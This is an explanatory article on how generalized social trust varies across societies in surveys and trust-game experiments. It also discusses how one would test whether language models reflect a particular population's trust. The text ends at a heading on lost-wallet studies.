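# Whose level of social trust language models reflect

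## What generalized trust is and what it means to ask it of a model

Generalized trust, also called social trust, is the expectation that strangers will usually act decently. Social scientists mostly measure it with a single survey question. The World Values Survey, which has interviewed national samples around the world for decades, asks whether, generally speaking, "most people can be trusted" or "you need to be very careful in dealing with people". More than 60% of respondents in the Nordic countries choose the first answer, compared with as few as 5% in Colombia and Peru, according to Our World in Data's *When asked if most people can be trusted, responses vary significantly*.

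A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, will usually answer the same question. Its answer will be close to some country's, but one matching number doesn't show that the model takes, say, a Swedish or a Peruvian view of strangers. A model's view of strangers still matters in practice, because assistants constantly deal with people they know nothing about. In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) trained copies of one model on invented documents about the people who use AI. The copy trained on accounts of exploitative users attributed bad intent to 78% of harmless requests, while no other copy did so for more than 2%.

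### Strangers, one's own people, and institutions

The OECD defines trust as a person's belief that someone else, or an institution, will "act consistently with their expectations of positive behaviour". Algan's *Trust and social capital* defends this definition, which covers both generalized and particularized trust. *Three forms of trust and their association* (Newton and Zmerli, 2011) describes generalized trust as extending to people one has never met and who are socially unlike oneself. Particularized trust extends only to specific people or groups, such as family, neighbours or members of one's own religion. Edward Banfield's 1958 study of a southern Italian town he called Montegrano describes people who had only particularized trust. They relied on their families and presumed that everyone else, including politicians, was out for himself.

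Researchers disagree about how particularized and generalized trust relate. *Trust and its determinants* (Murtin, Fleischer and colleagues, 2018) reports that the relationship is typically negative, since people with strong family ties tend to trust strangers less. Newton and Zmerli found a positive association in World Values Survey data from 2005–07, and concluded that particularized trust seems necessary for generalized trust but is not sufficient. On either account, the trust a model expresses in neighbours is poor evidence of how much it would express in strangers.

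Institutional trust is trust in bodies such as parliaments, courts and the police. Newton and Zmerli found another asymmetric relationship here, in which trust in other people appears to be necessary but not sufficient for political trust.

Researchers also disagree about whether generalized trust is a forecast. Uslaner, in *Trust Across the Globe and Time*, calls it moralistic, meaning that people learn it early from their parents and it does not depend on their later experiences. If he is right, a yes to the survey question expresses a view about how one ought to regard strangers as much as a guess about how they will behave. This matters particularly for models because developers train assistants to be courteous and fair-minded, so a model's yes may reflect courtesy without any forecast of how strangers will behave.

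Trust also differs from trustworthiness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* entry describes trust as an attitude towards others and trustworthiness as a property of the person being trusted. The trust game measures the two separately. A sender hands over part of a sum, the experimenter multiplies that amount, and the receiver decides how much to return. The amount sent measures trust, and the share returned measures trustworthiness. *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games* (2026) looks only at the receiver's side, reasoning that people who delegate work to a model are usually the ones taking the risk. If a model returns half of everything it receives, that shows how it treats those who rely on it, but not what it expects of them.

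Trusting others and being trustworthy are easy to confuse in people because the two are somewhat correlated. Our World in Data's *Trust* recounts a 2000 study in which Edward Glaeser and three co-authors found that people who express trust in surveys tend to be trustworthy themselves. The same survey answers only weakly predicted how much they would entrust to somebody else.

Many philosophers would add that trust requires vulnerability to betrayal. People rely on an alarm clock and are disappointed when it fails, but they don't feel betrayed. A model that sends ten imaginary dollars has nothing obvious to lose, so on this strict view it may never trust anyone. Survey researchers use a less demanding notion, which requires only an expectation about strangers or a choice that reflects one. One can test a model for either without settling whether it can be betrayed.

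### How a model arrives at an answer

Developers build a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word or word fragment across an enormous body of text, written in the voices of many people, real and invented. In post-training, developers train it further, using example replies and scores for better and worse ones, until it behaves as an assistant. Marks and colleagues (2026), as summarized in *Story Imprinting* (2026), proposed that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters and that post-training selects and refines one of them. The prompt, which is all the text the model receives before it replies, can shift the model towards a different character. A default answer is the one the model gives when the prompt names no country, culture or character.

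The last step involves chance. The model computes a probability for every possible next word, and the software draws one. A setting called temperature controls the draw. At temperature T, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they sum to one. Suppose a model gives 70% to the trusting answer and 30% to the careful one. At a temperature of 1, a hundred runs yield about 70 trusting answers. At 0.5, they yield about 84. *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?* (Mannekote, Davies and colleagues, 2025) usually used 0.05 in its trust-game experiments, which would put the odds at about 23 million to one in favor of the trusting answer. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) used deterministic decoding, which removes chance from this step.

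Low temperature settings make results easier to reproduce, but a hundred identical answers at such a setting do not mean that the model is certain. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023) avoids this problem by measuring the probabilities of the answer options directly.

### Statements, predictions, acts and roles

A test of a model's trust may record any of four things. The first is the model's stated view of people, which a researcher can elicit with the standard trust question. *Should LLMs be WEIRD?* (2025), whose title abbreviates "Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic", uses the survey that contains this question. The second is the model's prediction of what people will do, such as how much of $30 a stranger would hand back. The third is the model's own behavior when something is at stake, such as how much of $10 it sends to an unknown partner. The fourth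 is its portrayal of a human character, such as a retired teacher in Lima deciding whether to lend a stranger money.

Kumar and colleagues collected statements, predictions and acts from the same models, and the three gave inconsistent results. They trained copies of Qwen3-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on sets of documents that described the same tasks and differed only in users' motives, which were helpful in one set and exploitative in another. On a six-item trust questionnaire, the copy trained on exploitative users scored well below the other trained copies. It also expected less money back from a stranger than the copy trained on helpful users did. Yet it acted more trustingly than the original model, sending strangers more money.

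The copies' predictions and actions also diverged. When the partner was an AI user with a record of ten generous exchanges, both copies predicted that sending the full $10 would return about $15, but the copy trained on helpful users sent about $8.60 and the other sent only $3.70.

Part of the explanation is that a transfer can have several motives. A player may send money out of generosity or a taste for gambling, without particularly trusting the partner. Murtin and colleagues found a similarly weak link between survey answers and behaviour among people in six countries. The answers captured a belief about others' trustworthiness, while behaviour in the game reflected willingness to cooperate and the player's own trustworthiness. So a gap between a model's answers and its transfers does not in itself make the model unlike people. Experimenters can separate some of the motives. After a record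 of exploitation, the suspicious copy of Qwen sent $0.08 to a person and $7.19 to a random device with an identical record, which suggests distrust of people rather than a general dislike of risk.

The form of the question matters too. The standard trust question forces a choice, and people mostly accept this. In Pew Research Center's *Spring 2025 Global Attitudes Survey* (2025), which asks a similar two-way question, no more than 3% of respondents in any country failed to pick a side, except in Israel, where 8% did. Models often decline to choose when they are allowed to. Mahajan and colleagues let 24 models reply "depends" or "equal preference" when comparing abstract values such as truthfulness and privacy, and the models gave such replies between 48% and 100% of the time. For Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, a Meta model from 2024, excluding these replies raised the rank correlation between stated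 values and forced choices in concrete dilemmas from about 0.2 to about 0.7. None of these items was about trust in strangers, but the same problem probably affects the trust question, where a forced yes may reflect only a very slight leaning.

In *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026) compared models' stated values with their actions across 4,941 scenarios and found that the gap between them persisted even when the models reasoned explicitly first.

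"At stake" also applies only loosely here. In Kumar and colleagues' games, the dollars exist only in the prompt. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) comes closer to a real consequence by requiring twenty models to carry out the tasks they choose, but it studies which tasks models prefer, not whom they trust.

Role-play adds another difficulty, because a model can describe how a kind of person behaves and then play that person differently. Mannekote and colleagues asked three older models, Llama 3.1 in two sizes and Gemma 2, how traits such as age affect trust, then had each model play 50 characters as senders in the trust game. When asked to rank age groups by interpersonal trust, with no mention of the game, the larger Llama gave exactly the reverse of the order in its own play, but its ranking matched when the question was about dollars sent. With only 50 characters, the result for any single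 trait is fragile, but mismatches appeared across traits and models.

*ANIMASK* (2026), a study of role-play in simulated stories, traces one cause to the model's default behaviour. A character could describe its persona accurately in an interview and then make the same decision the model makes without the persona. At about three quarters of decision points, the default action already fitted the persona, so characters often seemed faithful when the model was only doing what it would have done anyway. When a persona does change behaviour, the change may come from a stereotype. *Persona-Conditioned Risk Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) found that GPT-4.1, a 2025 OpenAI model, gambled very differently as poor and as wealthy characters, but the data could not show whether the model drew on knowledge of how such people decide or on a stereotype. The same uncertainty applies when a model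 plays a wary Brazilian.

### Resembling a population and inheriting from it

To reflect a population's trust, a model must at least show a similar level of trust. If 60% of a country's adults say that most people can be trusted, about 60% of the model's answers, or of its probability, should fall on that option. The wording must also match, because Pew's alternative answer, that most people can't be trusted, is harsher than advice to be careful. Even then, a matching level is weak evidence, because different countries can have similar levels. Pew's 2025 figures are 55% in the United States, 57% in Spain and 53% in Indonesia, so a model at 55% would be close to all three.

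The spread of answers should be similar too. If half the players in a population send a stranger nothing and half send the full $10, a model that sends $5 every time matches the average but none of the players. For a yes-or-no question, the share of yeses already determines the spread, so this requirement matters only for scales and sums of money. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* set the pattern for such comparisons by comparing a model's whole distribution of answers with those of a population and its subgroups. Still, a hundred answers sampled from one model are not equivalent to answers from a hundred people, and a low sampling temperature can narrow their spread.

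Finally, the model should reproduce differences in trust between groups of people. In France, 61% of adults with more education say most people can be trusted, compared with 35% of those with less, according to Pew Research Center's *Where most people trust others and where they don’t around the world* (2025). A model that reflects France should show a gap of about that size when it plays French characters. *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (2026) runs a check like this with World Values Survey items, including items on trust in people of another religion or nationality. This requirement is the most demanding and the most vulnerable to the weaknesses of role-play.

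All of this concerns resemblance, whereas inheritance concerns cause. A model inherits its level of trust if text by or about certain people, or the judgments of those who rated its replies, produced that level, and other text or raters would have produced a different one. A model might match Sweden because it learned from Swedish writing, or because its developers rewarded kind remarks about everybody. Comparing survey percentages cannot separate these explanations, but changing the training and measuring again can. Kumar and colleagues did this on a small scale. When documents about exploitative users made up 1% of the training text, the model endorsed the bleak account of users 64% of the time, compared with 13% after training on ordinary web text alone.

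That experiment shows that descriptions of people can change a model's expectations of them, but not that any nation's writing set the level of trust in a commercial assistant. An assistant could plausibly inherit some of its trust from pretraining. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that internal directions linked to character traits form early in pretraining and still steer the model after post-training. But *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes a view in which post-training assembles the assistant from fragments of many speakers, and its values come from whatever those fragments contain. A model built that way could closely match one country's level of trust without having inherited it from that country.

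## How trust in strangers differs between societies in surveys

The latest complete figures on trust in strangers come from the Integrated Values Surveys, which combine the World Values Survey with the European Values Study. Pallavi Rao's *Believe A Dane, Not An Albanian* uses them to rank 90 countries and territories by the share of adults who say that most people can be trusted, rather than that one needs to be very careful. Denmark ranks first with 74% and Albania last with 3%. According to Our World in Data's *Agree "Most people can be trusted"* (2025), the data labelled 2022 come from interviews held between 2017 and 2022, and the totals include people who said "don't know". The World Values Survey began its next round in January 2024 and planned to finish it in 2026.

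The table shows these figures alongside those Pew Research Center collected in 2025. In Pew's survey, the alternative answer was that most people can't be trusted. A dash means Pew did not survey the country.

| Country | Integrated Values Surveys, 2017–2022 (%) | Pew, 2025 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 74 | – |
| Norway | 72 | – |
| Sweden | 63 | 83 |
| China | 63 | – |
| United Kingdom | 43 | 64 |
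| United States | 37 | 55 |
| Japan | 34 | 65 |
| India | 17 | 38 |
| Turkey | 14 | 14 |
| Nigeria | 13 | 31 |
| Greece | 8 | 45 |
| Brazil | 7 | 22 |
| Indonesia | 5 | 53 |
| Colombia | 5 | – |

Trust in the United States (37%) is half that in Denmark, and closer to the level in Hong Kong (36%) and Belarus (40%) than in Iceland, the least trusting Nordic country (62%). It is lower still in France (26%), Portugal (17%) and Greece (8%). Because Western countries differ this much, anyone who finds "Western" trust in a model has to say which country they mean. China ties with Sweden, so on its face it is one of the most trusting societies in the world.

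Trust also varies considerably within countries. In Britain in 2022, 34% of Generation Z and 54% of baby boomers thought most people could be trusted, according to the Policy Institute at King's College London's *UK public among most trusting in world*. Pew Research Center found that 29% of White adults and 12% of Black adults in Brazil trusted most people. German adults with an unfavourable view of the right-wing party Alternative for Germany were 33 percentage points more likely to trust others than its supporters were.

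### What the alternative answer changes

Almost every country scores higher in Pew's survey, but the increase varies widely. It is 18 points in the United States, 31 in Japan and 48 in Indonesia, while Turkey's score doesn't change.

The passage of time explains little of the gap between Pew's results and those of the other surveys. Pew had already recorded 64% in Japan and 53% in the United States in 2020, within the years the other surveys covered. The method of interviewing also seems to matter little. In 2024 Pew polled Hungary and Poland both by telephone and face to face, and the two methods gave 37% and 40% in Hungary and 48% each time in Poland. The most likely main cause is therefore the wording. A person may think most strangers are decent and still advise care because a few aren't. The standard trust question makes that person choose between trust and caution, while Pew's version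 doesn't. Wording is a less certain explanation for Indonesia, where the share in Pew's own polls rose from 41% to 53% in a single year.

The wording of the question can reverse the order of countries. The United States is slightly ahead of Japan on the standard question and ten points behind on Pew's. The choice of question also affects how a model compares with people, since a model that gave the trusting answer half the time would look more trusting than Americans on the standard question but less trusting on Pew's.

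Even so, Our World in Data found that countries scoring high on trust in the World Values Survey tend to score high in other surveys too. Peru, for instance, scores very low in both the World Values Survey and Latinobarómetro, a Latin American poll. Many Peruvians also say that others would try to take advantage of them.

### Who counts as "most people"

China's score raises a different problem, which is that respondents may interpret "most people" differently. A villager may think of neighbours, while someone in a large city may think of passers-by. If so, two groups can answer yes at the same rate but differ in how much they trust strangers. Researchers call the breadth of the group a respondent has in mind the radius of trust.

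Delhey, Newton and Welzel (2011), in *How General Is Trust in "Most People"?*, estimated the radius from other questions in the World Values Survey, which ask respondents to rate their trust in six groups on a four-point scale. Family, neighbours and people one knows personally make up the in-group score. People one meets for the first time, people of another religion and people of another nationality make up the out-group score. Within each country, a regression then estimates how closely answers to the standard question follow each score. If people who answer yes trust foreigners and new acquaintances more than other respondents do, but differ little in how much they trust their neighbours, "most people" mainly means out-groups and the radius is wide. If they differ mainly in trusting their neighbours more, the radius is narrow. The adjusted score combines the share of yeses with the radius,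 which lowers the score of a country where many people say yes but the radius is narrow.

In 41 of the 51 countries studied, "most people" mainly meant out-groups, so the standard question roughly measures what researchers intend in those countries. The radius of trust was wider in rich countries and much narrower in Confucian ones. Marginal Revolution's *How far does the radius of trust extend?* (2014), a blog post on the study, reports that South Korea fell 18 places in the ranking after the correction and Thailand fell 17, and that China was also among the countries that moved most. Argentina, Poland and Slovenia rose most, and Sweden, Switzerland and Norway topped the corrected ranking. Welzel told a reporter for The Local's *Survey* (2011) that people in the Asian countries with the narrowest radius trust "familiar people, but not … strangers".

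The data behind that correction are well over a decade old, so one can't simply apply it to China's current 63%, but more recent evidence points the same way. The Policy Institute also asked people whether they trust those they meet for the first time. Of 24 countries, including China, the shares who said they did were highest in Sweden (74%), Norway (68%) and Britain (52%). If respondents in China answered this question too, fewer than 52% of them trust people they meet for the first time, even though far more Chinese than British people say that most people can be trusted.

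The choice of question can also change conclusions about who in China trusts strangers. Earlier studies that asked about "most people" found the highest trust in rural areas and less developed cities. Steinhardt and Delhey (2020), in *Socio‑Economic Modernization and the "Crisis of Trust" in China*, used separate questions about in-groups and out-groups, with data on more than 1,900 people in 61 counties and urban districts. They found substantially more trust in out-groups in the more developed places, while trust in familiar people did not vary with development. They argue that the "most people" question largely measures trust in people respondents already know.

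Distrust of strangers in China also appears open to change. Yao and Murnighan (2017), in *Understanding the trust deficit*, noted that people there generally do not trust strangers and ran three experiments on what might change this. People's trust rose when members of an out-group supported, helped or trusted them.

André van Hoorn criticised the correction in 2014, arguing that the radius of trust is a separate construct from the level of trust. Delhey, Newton and Welzel defended their approach in the same journal issue, in *The Radius of Trust Problem Remains Resolved* (2014). Keeping the two separate is useful when testing a model, because a single adjusted score can't show whether a country has few trusting people or many people who trust a small circle. A model also has no neighbours or relatives, so nobody knows in advance which people its answer about "most people" refers to. Asking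 it about the six groups separately would be more informative.

### Trust and assurance

People with a narrow radius of trust can still cooperate well. The social psychologist Toshio Yamagishi distinguished trust from assurance, and compared the United States with Japan to show the difference. He defined trust as the belief that other people are good-natured or honest, and assurance as the expectation that they will cooperate because the relationship gives them reason to. A shopkeeper who sees the same customers every week can sell to them on credit without any opinion of their characters, because a customer who didn't pay would lose access to the shop and the respect of the neighbours.

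Lin and Gelfand (2025), in *Do Conceptualizations and Measures of Trust Reflect a WEIRD Bias?*, summarize research by Yamagishi and his colleagues, who found that Americans were more likely than Japanese people to believe that others are intrinsically trustworthy. According to this research, close and lasting commitments in collectivistic societies reduced the uncertainty of dealing with others, so people had less need for that belief. Later researchers added that people in individualistic societies move around more and meet more strangers, so a general willingness to trust is more useful to them.

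Current surveys support this contrast only weakly. Americans score three points higher than the Japanese on the standard question but ten points lower on Pew's. The two countries may have changed since Yamagishi's comparisons of the 1990s. The questions also don't distinguish trust from assurance. A person in Tokyo may expect a stranger to return a lost wallet because of the stranger's character, or because of customs and rules that nearly everyone follows, and either belief would justify answering that most people can be trusted. A language model's prediction that a stranger will behave honestly is ambiguous in the same way, unless the tester varies whether the stranger could get away with cheating.

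### Do the measures favour WEIRD societies?

Lin and Gelfand argue that researchers built their measures around the kind of trust found in WEIRD societies. This trust is impersonal, because it isn't directed at particular people, and unconditional, because people trust by default until someone proves them wrong. Societies that establish trust through relationships therefore score low, they argue, on measures designed for other societies. They call this the "home-field disadvantage", a term from the psychologist Douglas Medin and his colleagues.

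A search for datasets that measured trust in more than 30 countries found five. Three are surveys. The World Values Survey supplied the standard question, a global survey of economic preferences asked people whether they assume that others have only the best intentions, and a third survey described two scenarios about trusting strangers. The other two datasets record behaviour. One combines trust-game studies from 1995 to 2011 and measures trust by the share of money that senders handed over. The other uses a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players do best together if both contribute, though each gains by holding back.

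Lin and Gelfand then correlated each measure with five characteristics of the countries. Two are indexes of cultural similarity to the United States. One compares countries' answers in the World Values Survey, and the other uses the Gallup World Poll and is based on how accurately a machine-learning program can tell a country's respondents from Americans. The third, institutional quality, averages ratings of government effectiveness, rule of law and control of corruption. Individualism is based on census data such as family size, divorce rates and the number of multi-generation households, and education is the share of people with at least some college. A correlation of 1 means that two measures rise together perfectly, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship.

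| Measure of trust (number of countries) | Similarity to US, World Values Survey | Similarity to US, Gallup | Institutional quality | Individualism | Education |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most people can be trusted (69) | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.14 |
| Others have the best intentions (77) | −0.16 | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| Trust in strangers, two scenarios (100) | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.02 |
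| Trust game, share sent (35) | 0.21 | −0.01 | 0.29 | 0.29 | −0.06 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, contribution (42) | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| Average from meta-analysis | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.11 |

When Lin and Gelfand combined the two similarity measures, the average correlation with trust was 0.16 (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.28). Institutional quality and individualism each had a correlation of 0.37 with trust, and education had no statistically significant relationship with it. Lin and Gelfand conclude that the prevailing measures are "deeply rooted in WEIRD cultural assumptions".

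The link with similarity to the United States is weak. A correlation of 0.16 accounts for less than 3% of the variation between countries. The correlation is higher for the standard question, at 0.39 on the first index, but that index and the trust answers come from the same survey, so they are not fully independent. Similarity to the United States is also an odd measure of a bias towards high scorers, because the United States scores far below Denmark.

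The correlation with institutional quality is much stronger, but mainly for one measure. It is 0.70 for the standard question and averages about 0.26 for the other four. For the share sent in trust games it is only 0.29. The survey answer may reflect something besides willingness to trust a stranger, such as satisfaction with how one's society works. Another possible explanation is that the game data are noisier. They cover half as many countries, and more than two thirds of the studies used North American or European samples, so some other countries' averages probably rest on very few experiments. With 35 countries, the 95% interval around 0.29 runs from about −0.05 to 0.57. The interval around 0.70 runs from about 0.56 to 0.80. Chance alone probably didn't produce the whole difference. Noisy measurement also pulls correlations towards zero, but how much of the gap this explains is not yet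 known.

Even a correlation of 0.70 wouldn't establish bias, because a fair measure would also show more trust where institutions work well. Courts that enforce contracts and police who don't take bribes make it safer to rely on strangers. Lin and Gelfand themselves cite an experiment in which people who experienced simulated institutions that deterred corruption then trusted strangers more in a trust game. Showing bias would require evidence that people who trust strangers equally answer the question differently because of where they live.

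The radius problem is such a case, but in China and South Korea it works against Lin and Gelfand's argument. The standard question makes trust in strangers look higher than it is there, and correcting it widens the gap with Scandinavia. Pew's wording raises some low scores sharply, especially Indonesia's, which suggests that the advice to "be very careful" depresses scores in some places. But a gap between richer and poorer countries remains. A median of 59% of people trust most others in the 16 high-income countries that Pew surveyed, compared with 27% in the nine middle-income ones.

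Lin and Gelfand's objection to the label "low-trust society" is better supported. In the same 2025 survey, Pew asked people to rate the morality and ethics of others in their country, and Pew Research Center's *Views of other people and views about political reform* compares the two answers. In India, 38% said most people can be trusted, but 88% rated their compatriots' morals as good. The figures were 20% and 72% in Kenya, and 44% and 55% in France. National pride may explain some of the good ratings. Still, many Indians and Kenyans evidently don't trust most people but don't think badly of them either, so a low trust score doesn't imply a low opinion of human nature.

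The five datasets can't show whether such societies have more trust of other kinds, because they all measure trust in strangers or in people generally. The limited evidence doesn't suggest a simple trade-off. In the Policy Institute's comparison of 24 countries, 98% of British people trusted those they know personally. This put Britain joint top with Sweden and Norway, two of the countries where trust in strangers is highest.

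The surveys probably record a real difference between societies in how readily people trust strangers, although its size depends heavily on the question asked. They don't support ranking societies by overall trust.

### What people inherit and what they learn

People who move to a country with better institutions should gradually trust more if good institutions raise trust, but if parents pass trust on, as Uslaner holds, the old country's effect should last for generations. The descendants of immigrants help to separate these possibilities because they live under the same laws as their neighbours but differ in ancestry. In 2008 Uslaner reported that Americans whose grandparents came from Nordic countries tended to be more trusting than other Americans. Yann Algan and Pierre Cahuc, in *Inherited Trust and Growth* (2010), likewise found that the trust of immigrants' descendants in the United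 States correlated with trust in their families' countries of origin. Some of the old country's influence evidently persists, though these correlations don't rule out considerable adaptation to the new one.

Immigrants to Canada tend to be more trusting than the native-born, according to *Who do you trust?*, a conference paper on the Canadian radius of trust. Their general trust stays fairly constant over the years rather than drifting towards the local average, but their trust in other Canadians declines the longer they stay. Experience may change what people think of a particular group without much affecting their view of people in general.

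However, trust can change considerably across a whole population. Steinhardt and Delhey point to large increases in Germany and Italy after the Second World War and in Denmark since the 1980s, and to a substantial decline in the United States since the 1970s. In Britain, the share of people who trust most others fell to 29% in 1999 and rose to 46% in 2022. Younger generations replacing older ones can't explain all of that rise, because the Policy Institute found that trust also doubled among British people born before 1945, from 28% in 2005 to 56% in 2022, when the youngest of them were in their late seventies. Part of this increase may be because more trusting people live longer, but a doubling is hard to reconcile with the view that people settle their level of trust in childhood.

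These changes make it harder to claim that a model has inherited a nation's level of trust. A model learns from text written over many decades, so even one trained only on American writing might reflect the higher trust of the 1960s as well as the level pollsters find today.

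## How people in different societies act when trust can cost them

People risk nothing by telling an interviewer that most people can be trusted. Economists have therefore also run experiments in which people can entrust real money to a stranger, who may keep it. These experiments mainly measure how far people will rely on strangers. Other experimenters test whether strangers deserve that trust by handing in "lost" wallets and waiting to see whether anyone contacts the owner.

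### The trust game

Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe (1995), in *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*, designed the game that most of the laboratory research uses. Two strangers, a sender and a receiver, each get $10. The sender may pass any part of their $10 to the receiver. The experimenter triples that amount, and the receiver decides how much of the tripled sum to return. Each pair plays only once. According to EconPort's *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*, a teaching page on the experiment, the procedure was double-blind, which kept every player's decisions anonymous. Players couldn't build a reputation, sign a contract or punish each other. In Yamagishi's terms, the design removes assurance, so the sender can rely only on trust.

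If both players care only about their own money, the receiver keeps everything, since there is nothing to gain by handing money back. The sender foresees this and sends nothing. Each goes home with $10, although they would have had $40 between them if the sender had passed everything.

Real players behaved differently. *Reciprocal Motives*, a later paper on the game, recounts that 28 of the 32 senders in the first treatment passed more than $1. Of the 28 receivers, 11 handed back more than the sender had passed, so the other 17 senders broke even at best. In a second treatment, players learned how earlier pairs had played, and Berg and colleagues concluded that knowing this history can strengthen the link between trust and reciprocity.

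### When sending pays

If the sender passes x dollars and the receiver returns a share r (the return ratio) of the tripled sum, the sender finishes with 10 − x + 3rx dollars, or 10 + (3r − 1)x. Sending money therefore pays on average only if r is greater than one third.

| Return ratio | Money back per dollar sent | Sender's final sum after sending $5 | Sender's final sum after sending $10 |
|---|---|---|---|
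| 0.20 | $0.60 | $8.00 | $6.00 |
| 0.30 | $0.90 | $9.50 | $9.00 |
| 0.333 | $1.00 | $10.00 | $10.00 |
| 0.372 | $1.12 | $10.58 | $11.16 |
| 0.50 | $1.50 | $12.50 | $15.00 |

In pooled experiments with people, the average return ratio is 0.372, so each dollar sent brings back about $1.12. At a ratio of 0.30, it brings back only 90 cents. A sender who wants to maximize expected earnings should send all $10 in the first case and nothing in the second. Two people with almost the same opinion of strangers could thus make opposite choices, and the amounts they send would greatly exaggerate the difference between their opinions. Sending $5 maximizes expected earnings only at a ratio of exactly one third, where every amount is equally good. Someone who sends half must therefore have another aim, such as limiting the possible loss.

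The break-even point also depends on how much the experimenter multiplies the money. In some versions the money only doubles, so the receiver must return more than half of it for the sender to gain. The pooled average combines games with different multipliers, so it only approximates what a sender can expect when the money triples.

The rules also affect what counts as a fair return. Under the original rules, a receiver who gets $30 also has their initial $10, so they must return $20, two thirds of the tripled sum, for both players to finish with the same amount. Returning half, a return ratio of 0.5, would leave the receiver $10 ahead. In many later experiments the receiver starts with nothing, so returning half splits the money evenly.

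### What the pooled experiments show

In *Trust games*, Johnson and Mislin (2011) combined 162 replications of the trust game with more than 23,000 participants. They found robust evidence that people send less in games played in Africa than in those played in North America.

Some of that gap between continents may reflect how much money senders can afford to lose, so it doesn't have to mean that people in African countries expect less of strangers. Even after an adjustment for local prices, $10 is a larger part of a poor person's income. *Cultures of Kindness*, an earlier working paper by Johnson and Mislin, cites a study in rural Bangladesh that suggests people trust less when more money is involved.

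The design of the experiment also affected behaviour. People sent less when a random draw decided who was paid or for which decisions, and when they played with a simulated partner. Receivers returned a smaller share if they were students, if they played both roles or if the multiplier was lower. But *Trust games* reports no significant effect of double-blind play, which suggests that people don't return money mainly to impress the experimenter.

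These effects complicate comparisons between countries. If one laboratory tests students and another tests villagers, the difference in returns may come from the kind of participant rather than the country. The working paper, which covered 84 replications in 29 countries, estimated that differences in procedure explained about 40% of the variance in the share sent and 30% of the variance in the share returned. The average share sent was 31% in one experiment that the paper cites and 76% in another.

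The sample also overrepresents North America and Europe. Lin and Gelfand point out that these regions supplied over 68% of the studies but have only 17% of the world's population. A model whose play matched the pooled average would therefore mainly resemble North American and European participants, so calling its behaviour typical of people in general would be misleading.

After Johnson and Mislin controlled for experimental procedure in their working paper, ethnic diversity and income inequality predicted how much receivers returned, but not how much senders passed. Where either was one standard deviation higher, average trustworthiness was about a third of a standard deviation lower. Surveys and earlier studies had linked the same two conditions to low social capital, a broad term for the norms and networks that help people cooperate. These conditions may affect how people treat those who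 rely on them more than they affect willingness to rely on others. The evidence is limited, however, because the paper had only 75 observations of trustworthiness, each an average from one experiment.

### Why people send money

Sending money can be a poor investment. In *Decomposing Trust and Trustworthiness*, Ashraf, Bohnet and Piankov (2006) quote a survey of the experiments by the economist Colin Camerer, which put the average return to trust at around zero. They remark that if people treated the game purely as an investment, they would keep making bad investments. The pooled ratio of 0.372 implies a slightly higher return, but an expected gain of 12% is modest compensation for the risk of losing everything they send. Some senders may be too optimistic about their partners, while others probably want something besides money.

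Generosity is one such motive. The sender knows that the other player receives three dollars for every dollar passed, so the game is an unusually efficient way to give. In *How to identify trust and reciprocity*, Cox (2004) separated generosity from trust by adding a game in which the receiver could not send anything back, so senders could not be betting on the receiver's honesty. If people pass $4 in that game and $6 in the ordinary one, only the extra $2 is evidence of trust. A third game measured how much receivers handed over when the sender had not chosen to trust them, to separate their generosity from their response to being trusted. Drucker and colleagues repeated the study in 2026 and reproduced only one of its two findings, so the size of the effects is less clear than the method.

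Ashraf and colleagues also combined trust games with dictator games, in which one player divides a sum and the other has no say. They found that the amount people sent in the trust game was closely related to what they expected to get back, but that unconditional kindness mattered as well.

People can send less money for reasons other than distrust. In lottery experiments by Charles Holt and Susan Laury, people became more averse to risk as the sums grew, and a person who dislikes gambling may keep the money whatever they think of their partner. People may also dislike betrayal itself. Iris Bohnet and Richard Zeckhauser reported in 2004 that people wanted better odds to gamble on another person's honesty than to take the same gamble on pure chance. Someone who fears betrayal could think strangers are fairly honest and still send little. Kumar and colleagues made a similar comparison by having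 their suspicious copy of Qwen play with both a person and a random device.

Two populations with identical beliefs about strangers could send different amounts in a trust game if one had more money to spare or cared less about losing it. Experimenters can measure those beliefs better by asking players how much they expect back, ideally with a reward for accurate answers.

### Do survey answers predict play?

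The evidence conflicts on whether individuals who give more trusting survey answers also send more money in experiments. The 2000 experiment by Glaeser and his co-authors linked trusting answers more closely with trustworthiness than with sending. According to Our World in Data, the experiment's questions about past acts of trust predicted how much people sent better than its questions about attitudes did, though both were weak predictors. Two later studies, by Dean Karlan and by Sergio Lazzarini and colleagues, also found only weak links between the standard trust question and sending. But Ernst Fehr and colleagues, who ran experiments with a representative sample in Germany, argued in 2003 that survey answers like these are associated with sending and not with returning.

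Comparisons between countries initially seemed to support Fehr's side. In 2012, Johnson and Mislin's *How much should we trust the World Values Survey trust question?* tested the survey question against their collection of trust games. Countries where more people say most others can be trusted had higher average transfers, but not higher average returns.

A correlation between national averages is no reason to expect one person's answers and transfers to agree, and the same caution applies to one model. A single answer or transfer contains a lot of chance variation, much of which disappears in an average over hundreds of people. The averages might also move together because both depend on something else, such as wealth.

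The comparison between countries is also weak because it relies on experiments that differ in their procedures and participants. A better test would use the same procedure everywhere and observe people who don't know they are in an experiment. The largest study of this kind used lost wallets.

### Lost wallets in 40 countries

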